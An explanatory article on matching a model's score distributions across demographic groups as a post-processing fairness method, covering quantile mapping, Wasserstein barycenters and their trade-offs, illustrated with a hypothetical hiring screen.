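# Matching model score distributions across groups as a post-hoc fairness method

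## What score distribution matching does and when it is used

Score distribution matching corrects the scores of a trained model that tends to score one group of people lower than another. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the scores with a different function for each group, so that every group has the same proportions of high, middling and low scores.

Suppose an employer screens job applicants with a model bought from a software company. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that they would do well in the job, and the employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.55. This selects 60% of the applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B. The employer suspects that the gap comes more from old hiring habits reflected in the vendor's training data than from the applicants themselves, but it cannot retrain the model and can work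 only with its scores.

The case is invented, but a similar pattern appeared in the recruitment testbed of *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023), where men took almost 70% of the top places in one ranking although the groups in the pool were equally large. Deleting the group label from the model's inputs often fails to help, because other inputs carry the same information. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such feature reveals little about a person's gender, but a whole browsing history reveals a lot.

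### Scores, ranks and quantiles

A score is the number a model gives a person before anyone uses it to make a decision. It may be a probability, as here, or an amount such as a predicted salary. The threshold is the score above which the employer selects a person.

Two functions describe how a group's scores are spread out, and each reverses the other. Suppose that each group has only five applicants:

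| Percentile rank | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The percentile rank of a score x in group s, written F_s(x), is the share of that group scoring x or less. The same score can rank high in one group and low in another. Four of the five applicants in group B score 0.50 or less, so F_B(0.50) = 0.8, but only two of the five in group A do, so F_A(0.50) = 0.4.

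The quantile function Q_s(u) takes a percentile rank u and returns the lowest score in group s whose percentile rank is at least u. In the table, Q_A(0.8) = 0.70 and Q_B(0.8) = 0.50, which are the scores of the second-best applicant in each group. Matching gives everyone in the same row of such a table the same new score.

### Equal selection at one threshold and at every threshold

Demographic parity means that the groups have equal selection rates at a given threshold. At a threshold of 0.55, the employer selects three of five applicants from A and one of five from B, so parity fails. A simple fix is to add 0.12 to every score in group B. The scores become 0.22, 0.32, 0.57, 0.62 and 0.72. Three of them exceed 0.55, so the selection rates are equal.

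The two groups' pass rates match only at the original threshold. If the employer has fewer interview slots next month and raises the threshold to 0.65, two applicants from A pass and one from B. If it lowers the threshold to 0.35 for a busy season, all five from A pass and three from B.

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022) point out in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* that practitioners typically keep adjusting the threshold while they judge whether a model meets their needs. The best threshold also depends on how much is lost from each kind of mistake. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan will want a high threshold, and will want to change it when those amounts change.

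Matching therefore has the stricter aim of making the groups' score distributions identical, which *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) calls strong demographic parity. Selection rates are then equal at every threshold, provided that the same threshold applies to everyone. The definition also covers scores that are used without a threshold. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) applies it to predicted salaries, where the candidate receives the predicted amount.

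Jiang and colleagues measure how far a model falls short by the expected gap in selection rates at a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1. They prove that this gap equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two score distributions, which is the average absolute difference between the groups' scores at the same rank. In the table, the differences are 0.30, 0.30, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.20, which average 0.23, so at a random threshold the selection rates differ by 23 percentage points on average. Adding 0.12 to group B's scores removes the gap at a threshold of 0.55, but the average gap is still 11 points, about half of what it was.

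A shift of this kind can reduce disparity at one threshold but increase it on average across thresholds. Jiang and colleagues tested one on a bank's marketing records, using a model that predicted whether a person would take out a term deposit. They shifted the scores of each of five age groups to equalise selection rates at a threshold of 0.5, and measured disparity as the sum of the differences between each group's selection rate and the overall rate. The shift reduced this sum from 0.135 to 0.018 at 0.5, but raised its average over 100 thresholds from 0.134 to 0.367. Matching the quantiles instead gave 0.016 at 0.5 and 0.020 on average.

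*Classification* gives one argument for equal distributions, that all groups have an equal claim to acceptance, and attributes the criterion's popularity partly to its often being the easiest to handle mathematically. An employer's case for equal distributions is strongest where people have reason to think that the scores repeat past discrimination. Chzhen and colleagues address this situation by treating the market salary as possibly discriminatory and looking for a fair salary close to it. The case is weaker where the gap in scores between groups reflects a real difference in the outcome, because equal selection rates can coexist with very unequal error rates.

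### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

Researchers usually sort fairness methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by reweighting or resampling the records, or by replacing the features with a representation that doesn't reveal the group. In-processing changes the training, typically by adding a penalty that grows with the difference between the groups' results. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs. Score distribution matching is a post-processing method. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Hort and colleagues that found fewer publications on post-processing (56) than on pre-processing (123) or in-processing (212).

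In-processing, which pursues accuracy and parity together during training, can produce the most useful model, as *Classification* notes, but the developer needs the raw data and control of the training pipeline. The employer in the example has neither, and many buyers are in the same position. Arévalo and Oliva (2026) observe in *CAFP* that many commercial systems run as cloud services that return only predictions. Post-processing is often the only option for someone who has just a finished model.

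Matching needs even less data than some other post-processing methods because it doesn't use outcomes. Training a model to predict job performance requires records of job performance, but fitting the map requires only scores and group labels, because the percentile ranks and quantile functions are computed from these alone. Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2025), who present *EquiPy*, a Python package for this kind of matching, name this as an advantage over the packages Fairlearn and OxonFair, whose methods for adjusting outputs do need outcomes. The difference matters considerably to employers, who cannot observe the job performance of applicants they didn't hire.

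Matching requires the group label of each new person at the moment of scoring, because the function that adjusts the score differs by group. It therefore can't be used where the label is missing or its use is prohibited. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) applies the technique to a face-analysis model with groups based on skin tone, in an industrial setting where the sensitive attribute is available when the model runs.

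For models that take the group as an input, Arévalo and Oliva propose avoiding the requirement by querying the model twice for each person, once with each group label, and averaging the two scores. This removes the label's direct influence, but other features that carry information about the group still affect the score, so the groups' score distributions may still differ.

### Fitting the map offline

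All the fitting happens offline, on stored data, before any adjusted score is used in a live decision. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) divides the construction into learning each group's distribution, finding a common distribution, and computing the map from each group's distribution to the common one. The employer also collects data at the start and runs a test at the end.

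1. **Collect scores and group labels.** The employer runs the model on past applicants and stores each score with the applicant's group. These records are the reference sample. They should resemble the people the model will score later.
2. **Estimate each group's distribution.** Sorting the scores within each group is enough. A score's position in the sorted list gives its percentile rank, and the score at a given position gives the quantile.
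3. **Build the map.** The employer chooses a target distribution for all groups to share, commonly a middle ground between the existing ones, and links each score to the score at the same rank in the target.
4. **Test the map on held-out data.** The employer applies it to people who played no part in the earlier steps, then compares the groups' selection rates over the whole range of thresholds.

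After matching, the groups' score distributions coincide almost by construction on the reference sample, so agreement there is little evidence that they will match on new data. Each estimated distribution depends partly on which people were in the sample, and the next batch of applicants will be different. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, therefore separate parity on the data used to fit the map from parity on held-out data. Chzhen and colleagues also take a precaution during fitting by splitting each group's reference sample in half and estimating the quantile function from one half and the percentile ranks from the other.

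At this stage, the employer can use held-out scores and group labels to check whether the groups now receive similar scores. To measure how much the adjustment has reduced accuracy, the employer again needs outcomes, this time from the held-out data, to test how well the adjusted scores predict them.

### How it differs from calibration and from group thresholds

Probability calibration also remaps a finished model's scores, sometimes with a different function for each group. It can be confused with matching, partly because some papers on matching call their reference sample a calibration sample. But calibration has a different purpose, which is to make scores agree with outcome rates. If scores are calibrated, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 turn out to have the predicted outcome. Platt scaling, a common technique, fits a small regression of the actual outcome on the model's score. *Fair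 Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses a logistic regression to predict whether Californians earn more than a fixed amount, then calibrates the scores separately for men and women by sorting them into 100 bins and correcting them against actual incomes.

Calibration thus requires outcome data, which matching does not, and it keeps any difference between groups that the outcomes support. The two aims usually conflict. If scores are calibrated within groups, a group's average score equals the share of its members who have the outcome. The averages in the table are 0.60 for group A and 0.37 for group B, so if those scores are calibrated, 60% of A and 37% of B would do well in the job. Matching gives both groups the same average, so at least one group's average score would no longer equal the share of its members who would do well. This is a real loss because ordinary training often produces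 roughly calibrated scores without special effort. *Classification* shows this for a random forest (a standard model that averages many decision trees) that predicts income from census data. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

Using a separate threshold for each group is more similar to matching. The employer could leave the scores unchanged and select applicants from A above 0.55 and applicants from B above 0.40. Three of five would pass in each group, and they would be the same people whom matching selects with a common threshold set to admit three of five. But if the employer raises the threshold for A to 0.65, it has to work out a new one for B, somewhere between 0.45 and 0.50. Matching does this for all thresholds in advance and produces an adjusted score that a colleague can use without knowing about the group thresholds. For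 a single fixed cut-off, separate thresholds are simpler and select the same people.

Separate group thresholds also make the use of group membership obvious, while matching tends to hide it. *Classification* reports the common objection that post-processing explicitly uses group membership by holding different groups to different thresholds. Matching also treats groups differently, but does so by adjusting their scores. Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out that a single threshold treats similar people alike but leaves acceptance rates unequal, while group thresholds equalise the rates but treat similar people differently. In the table, one applicant from each group has a score of 0.50. After matching, the applicant from B ranks well above the applicant from A only because of their groups, and in some settings the law may forbid an employer to use that ranking.

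## How a score is mapped by its rank within a group

To raise an applicant from group B to the level of group A, the employer finds the applicant's rank in group B and then reads off the score at that rank in group A. In symbols, a score x becomes

T(x) = Q_A(F_B(x))

where F_B(x) is the percentile rank in group B and Q_A is the quantile function of group A. This is quantile mapping. Group A serves as the target distribution here only to keep the arithmetic simple; with another target, the scores of both groups would change. The formula is also common outside fairness research. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes its use on photographs, where it gives one image the brightness distribution of another: the darkest pixels take the darkest values of the reference image, and so on up to the brightest.

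Suppose that five new applicants arrive from each group:

| Percentile rank | Score in A | Score in B | New score in B | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Three of the five applicants in group B score 0.40 or less, so F_B(0.40) = 0.6. The score at rank 0.6 in group A is 0.60, so the applicant in B who scored 0.40 gets a new score of 0.60. Mapping every score in B this way gives B the same set of scores as A and keeps B's applicants in the same order. At a threshold of 0.55, the selection rate in B rises from 20% to 60%, which matches the rate in A.

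Applicants from group A can lose interviews even though their scores have not changed. If the employer has only four interview slots, it would interview three applicants from A and one from B using the original scores, but two from each group using the new ones. The applicant from B who originally scored 0.50 would take the place of the applicant from A with 0.60.

Because the groups are the same size and no two applicants in a group have the same score, each applicant in B has exactly one counterpart in A. The method needs extra rules when group sizes differ or scores are tied.

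### Why rank matching preserves order and moves scores least

There are 120 ways to assign A's five scores to B's five applicants, and each gives the groups identical distributions. Strong demographic parity alone therefore doesn't determine who gets which score. The argument for matching by rank depends on two further properties.

Mapping scores by rank preserves order within the group. As *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) points out, the map applies two increasing functions in turn, so it is increasing too. An applicant who outscored another member of group B before the adjustment cannot score below that person afterwards. If the employer interviews the three highest scorers from B, they are the same three as before. The adjustment therefore preserves whatever skill the model had at ranking people within the group.

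The other property is that no alternative moves the scores less in total. Kamenetsky (2026), in *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching*, gives a short proof by uncrossing pairs of old and new scores. Two pairs cross when the applicant with the lower old score gets the higher new score. Suppose one applicant moves from 0.10 to 0.90 and another from 0.70 to 0.30. The movements of 0.80 and 0.40 add up to 1.20. If the two applicants exchange new scores, each moves by 0.20, and the total falls to 0.40.

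In general, let b ≤ b′ be two old scores and a ≤ a′ two new ones, and let h be any convex function that turns a difference between scores into a cost. Both the absolute difference and the squared difference qualify. Then

h(b − a) + h(b′ − a′) ≤ h(b − a′) + h(b′ − a).

The left side is the cost without a crossing, and the right side is the cost with one. Both pairs of differences have the same sum, but the crossed differences are further apart, and the total of a convex function over two such pairs is never lower for the pair that is further apart. Uncrossing therefore never raises the cost. The employer could start from any of the 120 assignments and uncross one pair after another until none remained, which would give the assignment by rank at no higher cost.

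Uncrossing does not always reduce the total movement. Group A's list already contains a score of 0.50, so the employer might leave B's applicant with 0.50 at that score and move the applicant with 0.20 up to 0.80. These two movements add up to 0.60, the same as under rank matching. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* explains that such ties occur because, when nobody moves down, the total movement is the sum of the new scores minus the sum of the old ones (here 3.10 − 1.90 = 1.20), regardless of who receives which score.

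Squared movement breaks the tie because it penalises one long move more than two short ones with the same total. The squares for these two applicants sum to 0.18 under rank matching and 0.36 under the alternative. Rank matching is only one of several maps that minimise total absolute movement, so an employer who uses that measure and still prefers rank matching does so because it preserves order.

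Paired applicants can differ in other respects even when their scores move only slightly. In *Fairness Through Matching*, Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, every perfectly group-fair model implicitly pairs members of one group with members of the other. They propose pairing people with similar inputs, such as education and experience, and training the model to give each pair similar scores. This would address a complaint that applicants with very different records end up with equal scores, but it requires retraining the model, which the employer in the example cannot do.

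### Three quantities that are always equal

The scores in the table move by 0.24 on average. This is the Wasserstein-1 distance, so it is also the average gap in selection rates over all thresholds. By Proposition 1 of Jiang and colleagues, it equals the expected share of decisions in group B that the adjustment changes, when the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Moving a score from x to T(x) changes the decision about that person only if the threshold lies between the two values. If the threshold is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the probability of this is the distance |x − T(x)|. The applicant who moves from 0.40 to 0.60 therefore has a 20% chance of a different decision, and the average chance across group B is 24%. This holds for any map, so a map that moves scores least on average also changes the fewest decisions on average.

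For the selection rates, the employer can count how many applicants pass as the threshold rises:

| Threshold | Selected from A | Selected from B | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 to 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 5 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 4 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
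| 0.70 to 0.80 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ten gaps add up to 2.4 and average 0.24.

The two averages agree because both equal the area between the curves F_A and F_B, plotted with scores on the horizontal axis and percentile ranks on the vertical axis. At any rank, the horizontal distance between the curves is the difference between the groups' scores, and averaging this distance over all ranks gives the area. At any threshold τ, the vertical distance is the difference between the groups' selection rates, because a group's selection rate is 1 − F(τ). Averaging this distance over all thresholds gives the same area.

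Jiang and colleagues prove this for smooth, strictly increasing curves. Consider a stretch of one curve from the point (x₁, y₁) to the point (x₂, y₂). The area below the stretch and the area to its left satisfy

∫F(x)dx + ∫Q(y)dy = x₂y₂ − x₁y₁

where the first integral runs from x₁ to x₂ and the second from y₁ to y₂. Now cut the graph wherever F_A and F_B meet. Between two neighbouring meeting points, the curves share both endpoints, so the right-hand side is the same for each. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

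∫(F_A − F_B)dx = ∫(Q_B − Q_A)dy.

Within each piece, one curve stays above the other, so the equation also holds for absolute differences. Adding up the pieces completes the proof.

The figure of 0.24 weights every threshold equally, even those no employer would use. If this employer only sets thresholds between 0.50 and 0.70, the relevant average gap is 0.30. The choice of map does not depend on the weights, however. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* notes that matching in sorted order remains optimal after any strictly increasing change of scale. If G(x) is the probability that the employer's threshold is at most x, then moving a score from x to T(x) changes the decision with probability |G(T(x)) − G(x)|, which is the distance the score moves when the scale is changed by G. Rank matching therefore still minimises the expected number of changed decisions, whether the threshold is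 usually near 0.5 or near 0.9.

The proposition counts all departures from the original model's decisions, whether they correct an error or introduce one.

### The binned version

Jiang and colleagues implement the map with bins instead of exact ranks:

1. Sort each group's scores and cut the list into 100 bins, each holding about 1% of the group.
2. Cut the target distribution into 100 bins in the same way.
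3. For each person, find the bin of their own group into which their score falls.
4. Replace the score by the value that marks the same bin in the target.

In the paper's text, the marking value is the highest score in the target bin, but in its formula it is the bin's lower edge. Both versions map every group's scores to the same 100 values, so the choice makes little difference to parity.

Binning loses the order of people within a bin, and using only two bins makes the loss extreme. Suppose group A is the target and each bin's lower edge is its marking value. The applicants from B with scores of 0.10 and 0.20 both move to 0.30, and the other three move to 0.60. If group A's scores go through the same bins, two of its applicants also receive 0.30 and three receive 0.60. The distributions match exactly, but the employer can no longer tell the best applicant in either group from the third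 best.

With 100 bins the loss is much smaller. The bank marketing data that Jiang and colleagues used has 32,950 people for training, divided by quantile into five age groups, so each bin within a group would hold about 66 people with the same adjusted score. The average rounding error is at most 0.01, because each bin holds 1% of the group and the bin widths add up to at most 1.

Individual errors can be larger where scores are sparse, as they often are near the top. If the highest 1% of target scores run from 0.80 to 0.99, everyone in that bin receives 0.80, and an employer looking for the top 0.5% cannot identify them from the adjusted scores. Exact ranks avoid this problem and require little computation. Kamenetsky matched a million points on a line in 0.11 seconds by sorting them.

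### Matching only averages and variances

A simpler adjustment adds a constant to every score in group B so that the groups have the same average. In the example, group A averages 0.62 and group B averages 0.38, so the constant is 0.24 and B's scores become 0.34, 0.44, 0.64, 0.74 and 0.94. Three applicants from each group then pass at a threshold of 0.55, and the average gap in pass rates over all thresholds falls from 24 percentage points to 4.8.

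The two lists also have equal variances, so stretching B's scores to match A's variance would change nothing. But the tails differ, so at a threshold of 0.92 the best applicant from B passes and the best from A does not.

The shift works here because the two distributions have similar shapes. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of two groups with the same average score but very different selection rates. One group has four scores of 0.4 and one of 0.9, and the other has six scores of 0.5, so both average 0.5. At a threshold of 0.45, the selection rates are 20% and 100%; at 0.55, they are 20% and 0%.

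Such cases can still occur when the variances match as well. Suppose that group A has one score of 0.30 and four of 0.55, while group B has four of 0.45 and one of 0.70. Both groups have an average of 0.50 and a variance of 0.01. At a threshold of 0.50, the employer selects 80% of A and 20% of B. An employer with few places will need a higher threshold, and at 0.60 it selects nobody from A and 20% of B.

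Han and colleagues found the same weakness in trained models. They trained a neural network on census survey data to predict whether people were employed, with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's average scores. That difference was 6.73 percentage points without the penalty and 0.39 with it. The average gap in selection rates over all thresholds fell less, from 7.12 points to 3.30. A developer who checked only the average scores would have thought the disparity was almost gone, although nearly half of the gap in selection rates remained.

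The gap in selection rates can be large at one threshold even when the average gap across thresholds is small. Kim and colleagues list several measures of distance between score distributions, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap in selection rates at any threshold. In the running example, this distance is 40 percentage points before any adjustment, 20 after the shift, and zero after rank matching.

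Jiang and colleagues report that researchers often settle for equal averages because stricter constraints are hard to impose during training. This is a weak reason in post-processing, where matching the whole distribution requires only sorting the scores.

### Models with several outputs

Rank matching works only if the employer can put any two people in order, which isn't always possible when a model gives each person two scores. *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a college that predicts how likely applicants are to accept an offer and how likely they are to complete the degree. If one applicant's predictions are (0.9, 0.3) and another's are (0.5, 0.8), neither ranks above the other.

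The college could match each output separately, but Li and colleagues show that this can leave large differences between the groups. Suppose half of group 1 is high on both outputs and half is low on both, while half of group 2 is high only on the first output and half is high only on the second. Half of each group is high on each output, so matching the outputs separately changes nothing. A college that requires high values on both outputs then admits half of group 1 and nobody from group 2.

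The college could restore an order by combining the outputs into one weighted score, and then match that score by rank. But the distributions would match only for those weights, and Li and colleagues point out that the weights may vary between colleges, majors and years.

Methods for several outputs have no natural order to preserve, so they instead move the outputs as little as possible, measured by squared distance, which is defined for any number of outputs. *Statistical optimal transport* explains that an increasing function of one variable is the derivative of a convex function, and that the least-movement map in higher dimensions is likewise the gradient of a convex function. But finding that map is harder than sorting scores. An exact matching of 8,000 points in two dimensions took Kamenetsky 11.5 seconds, about a hundred times as long as sorting a million points on a line.

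*The Fundamental Limits of Valid Transport Map Estimation* (2026) constructs higher-dimensional cases in which the least-movement map is harder to estimate from a sample than some other map to the same target. In one dimension, there is no such gap, and estimating the map is exactly as hard as estimating the target distribution.

The method of Li and colleagues has four steps:

1. For each pair of groups, compute the plan that moves one group's stored outputs onto the other's with the least squared movement. A plan may split one person among several destinations.
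2. For each stored person, average their positions across all the groups, weighted by group size. Together these averages form the target, an approximation to the Wasserstein barycenter (the distribution with the smallest weighted total squared distance to the groups' own).
3. Compute the least-movement plan from each group to this target, which gives every stored person new outputs.
4. For a new person, take a weighted average of the new outputs of stored people from the same group, giving most weight to those whose original outputs were closest. Statisticians call this kernel regression.

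The second step approximates the barycenter because computing it exactly is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. The total squared distance from the groups to the approximate target is at most twice the minimum.

The fourth step replaces the look-up by rank. Its accuracy depends on the bandwidth h, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the disparity that remains among new people. As h shrinks, the part of the bound due to averaging vanishes, but the part due to the limited sample grows because it contains 1/h⁴. A small bandwidth therefore gives a useful guarantee only with plenty of data, and beyond four outputs, each additional output increases the amount required.

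Li and colleagues tested joint matching on labels for face photographs and chest X-rays. At the same accuracy, it left less disparity than matching each output separately. They also applied it to the internal representations of two image models, which consist of 128 and 512 numbers per image. Plots of these representations showed the groups visibly apart after separate matching and closer together after joint matching. Li and colleagues do not prove that the method converges to the best fair map as the sample grows, and they caution that it may reduce accuracy more than some applications require.

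## Which shared distribution to aim at

Matching by rank determines which applicants get equal scores, but not what those scores are. Applicants at rank 0.6, who scored 0.60 in group A and 0.40 in group B, get the same new score under any target distribution. The employer could set that score at 0.60, at 0.40 or somewhere in between.

If the employer fills a fixed number of places from the top of the adjusted list, the choice of target distribution doesn't change who is selected. In the earlier example, the four interview slots go to the top two candidates from each group under any target that gives higher ranks higher scores. The target matters when a decision depends on the value of the score and not only on the ranking, for instance when a company pays the predicted salary or interviews everyone who scores above 0.55.

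### One group's scores, or everyone's combined

The simplest target is the distribution that one group already has. Moving B onto A's scores, as in the earlier example, lowers nobody's score, and six of the ten applicants pass the 0.55 threshold, up from four. If the employer instead moves A onto B's scores, A's average falls from 0.62 to 0.38, nobody's score rises, and only two applicants pass. Strong demographic parity holds in both cases.

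The employer could also combine everyone's scores in one list and use this pooled distribution as the target. An applicant at rank 0.6 in their own group then gets the score at rank 0.6 in the whole pool. Because A outscores B at every rank in this example, no score in A rises and no score in B falls. The overall distribution of scores stays the same, so the employer selects as many people as before at any threshold. This is useful if the employer chose its threshold to fit a budget.

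The pooled target can give very different scores to people whom the model scored almost alike. Suppose the groups are equally large, and A's scores all lie between 0.75 and 0.85 and B's between 0.15 and 0.25. The pooled scores form two clusters, so the lower half of A moves down to the bottom cluster and the upper half of B moves up to the top one. Two applicants with nearly identical scores on either side of A's median could end up 0.5 apart.

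### The average score at each rank

The Wasserstein-2 barycenter, the distribution with the smallest weighted total squared distance to the groups' own, avoids this by averaging the groups' scores at each rank. For distributions on a line, as *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) recalls, it is unique, and its quantile function is the mean of the separate quantile functions. The usual weights are the groups' shares of the population, p_A and p_B:

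| Percentile rank | Score in A | Score in B | Target, equal shares | Target, 80% A and 20% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

At a threshold of 0.55, the original scores select 60% of A and 20% of B. If the groups are equally large, the new scores select 40% of each, so one of the five applicants from A loses an interview and one from B gains one. If A makes up 80% of the pool, the new scores select 60% of each, so A's selection rate at this threshold stays the same even though every score in A falls.

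The average is the right choice because the squared distance between two distributions is the mean squared gap between their quantile functions. The employer can therefore choose the target's score q separately at each rank u, so as to minimise

p_A(Q_A(u) − q)² + p_B(Q_B(u) − q)².

The minimum is at the weighted mean, q = p_A Q_A(u) + p_B Q_B(u). Since both quantile functions rise with u, their weighted mean does too, so it is a valid quantile function.

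The same expression gives the cost. If the gap between the groups at some rank is d, an applicant from A moves by p_B d and an applicant from B by p_A d. The weighted sum of squares is

p_A(p_B d)² + p_B(p_A d)² = p_A p_B d²(p_B + p_A) = p_A p_B d²,

and averaging over ranks gives p_A p_B W2², where W2 is the distance between the two groups. The squared gaps in the table average 0.06, which is W2². The minimum cost is 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015 with equal shares and 0.16 × 0.06 = 0.0096 with shares of 80% and 20%.

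The average loss from this kind of fairness is thus largest when the groups are equal in size. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, found a similar effect with a different measure of loss. When they randomly removed members of the disadvantaged group from a census dataset, equalising selection rates caused a smaller drop in the model's precision, which is the share of selected people who have the predicted outcome.

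The average change can be small even when some applicants' scores change a lot. In the unequal pool, scores fall by an average of 0.048 in group A and rise by an average of 0.192 in group B, because B is smaller and its scores move most of the distance between the two groups.

The gains and losses cancel across the population because the target's mean, p_A times A's mean plus p_B times B's mean, equals the population mean before the adjustment. That mean is 0.50 with equal shares and 0.572 with unequal ones. The number of people selected can still change. In the unequal pool, a threshold of 0.55 selects 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% of all applicants with the original scores and 60% with the new ones.

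An employer might object to population weights because they give the majority more influence over the target. The employer could weight the groups equally instead, but in the unequal pool this would lower the average score from 0.572 to 0.50 and raise the average squared change in scores from 0.0096 to 0.015.

The target also depends on the scale used for averaging. Averaging 0.30 and 0.10 as probabilities gives 0.20, but averaging them as log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the scale logistic regression uses) and converting back gives 0.18. An employer that uses this target has to decide on which scale squared differences are meaningful.

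### The best fair prediction under squared error

The main theoretical argument for the Wasserstein-2 barycenter comes from Chzhen and colleagues. Let f(x, s) be the best possible prediction for a person with features x in group s, meaning the average outcome among all such people. Among all predictions g that have the same distribution in every group, they look for the one with the smallest expected squared error. Their Theorem 2.3 gives the answer:

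g(x, s) = Σ p_s′ Q_s′(F_s(f(x, s))), summed over all groups s′.

Applying it means finding the person's rank in their own group, looking up the score at that rank in every group, and averaging these scores, weighted by each group's share of the population. The theorem requires each group's predictions to have a density, which rules out ties.

The proof first reduces the problem to finding the fair g closest to f. The outcome Y equals f plus noise that averages zero, so the expected squared error of g is the expected squared error of f plus the expected squared distance between f and g. The choice of g affects only the second term.

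A fair prediction g has the same distribution, ν, in every group. Within each group s, g turns the distribution of f, written ν_s, into ν, which requires a mean squared change of at least W2²(ν_s, ν). The overall mean squared change from f to g is therefore at least the weighted sum of these squared distances. The barycenter is the ν that minimizes this sum. Mapping every group onto the barycenter by rank gives a fair prediction that attains the minimum, so no fair prediction has a smaller mean squared change. The formula then follows from the barycenter's quantile function.

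Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the result with salaries. They match each candidate from group 1 with the candidate from group 2 whose market salary has the same rank within group 2 as the first candidate's has within group 1. Both candidates then receive the average of the two salaries, weighted by each group's share of the population.

Suppose the first candidate belongs to a minority that makes up 20% of the population and would earn $40,000 on the market, while the majority counterpart would earn $50,000. Both now receive 0.2 × $40,000 + 0.8 × $50,000 = $48,000. Chzhen and colleagues point out that paying this pair now costs more, here $96,000 instead of $90,000. But the population has four majority candidates for every minority candidate, and the total pay for five such people is still $240,000, because the minority candidate gains $8,000 and the four majority candidates lose $2,000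 each.

Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet independently derived the same formula in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020). They interpret the fair score as an average of a person's own score and the scores of their counterparts in the other groups. If the model is already close to fair, these scores are nearly equal and the adjustment changes little.

The theorem covers the best possible prediction, which the vendor's model is unlikely to provide. Le Gouic and colleagues note that the same procedure can adjust any model, but it finds the fair scores closest to that model's scores, which may not be the closest to actual outcomes. The formula also does not minimise wrong yes-or-no decisions. For binary outcomes, Le Gouic and colleagues show that their expression differs from the increase in classification error, although it still applies to the scores before anyone sets a threshold.

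### Why the Wasserstein-1 barycenter favours the larger group

An employer may care more about how many of the model's decisions the adjustment changes than about squared error. The Wasserstein-1 distance measures this when the decision threshold is chosen at random, so Jiang and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 barycenter, the target with the smallest total distance from the groups' distributions when each group's distance is weighted by its share of the population.

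As before, the employer can solve the problem one rank at a time, now minimising

p_A|Q_A(u) − q| + p_B|Q_B(u) − q|.

Suppose that A makes up 80% of the pool and q starts at A's score. Moving q towards B's score by a small amount e adds 0.8e to the weighted distance from A and subtracts only 0.2e from the weighted distance from B. Each further step towards B increases the total at the same rate, so the best q at every rank is A's score. With two groups of unequal size, the Wasserstein-1 barycenter is therefore the distribution of the larger group.

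In general, the minimiser at each rank is a weighted median, a score with at most half the total weight below it and at most half above it. Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023), in *Wasserstein medians*, prove that a distribution with more than half the weight is always the unique minimiser. When two distributions have equal weight, there are many minimisers, including any mixture of the two. In the equal pool, matching to A's distribution, B's distribution, the pooled distribution or the average at each rank changes 12% of decisions.

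Only the smaller group's scores therefore change. If it is also the lower-scoring group, its members gain and nobody's score falls. But if A made up only 20% of the pool, the target would be B's distribution, so A's scores would fall by 0.24 on average and nobody in B would gain.

With three or more groups, there may be no majority group, and the weighted median can then come from different groups at different ranks. Suppose groups with shares of 40%, 35% and 25% have scores of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90 at some rank. The weighted median is 0.50 and the weighted mean is 0.52. If the highest score rose to 1.00, the mean would rise to 0.545 and the median would stay at 0.50. Carlier and colleagues show that, with equal weights, at least half of the distributions must be corrupted before the median can move arbitrarily far. This would be useful if one group's scores came from a faulty sample. The median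 also avoids the problem of scale, since it selects the same applicant's score whether scores are expressed as probabilities or log-odds.

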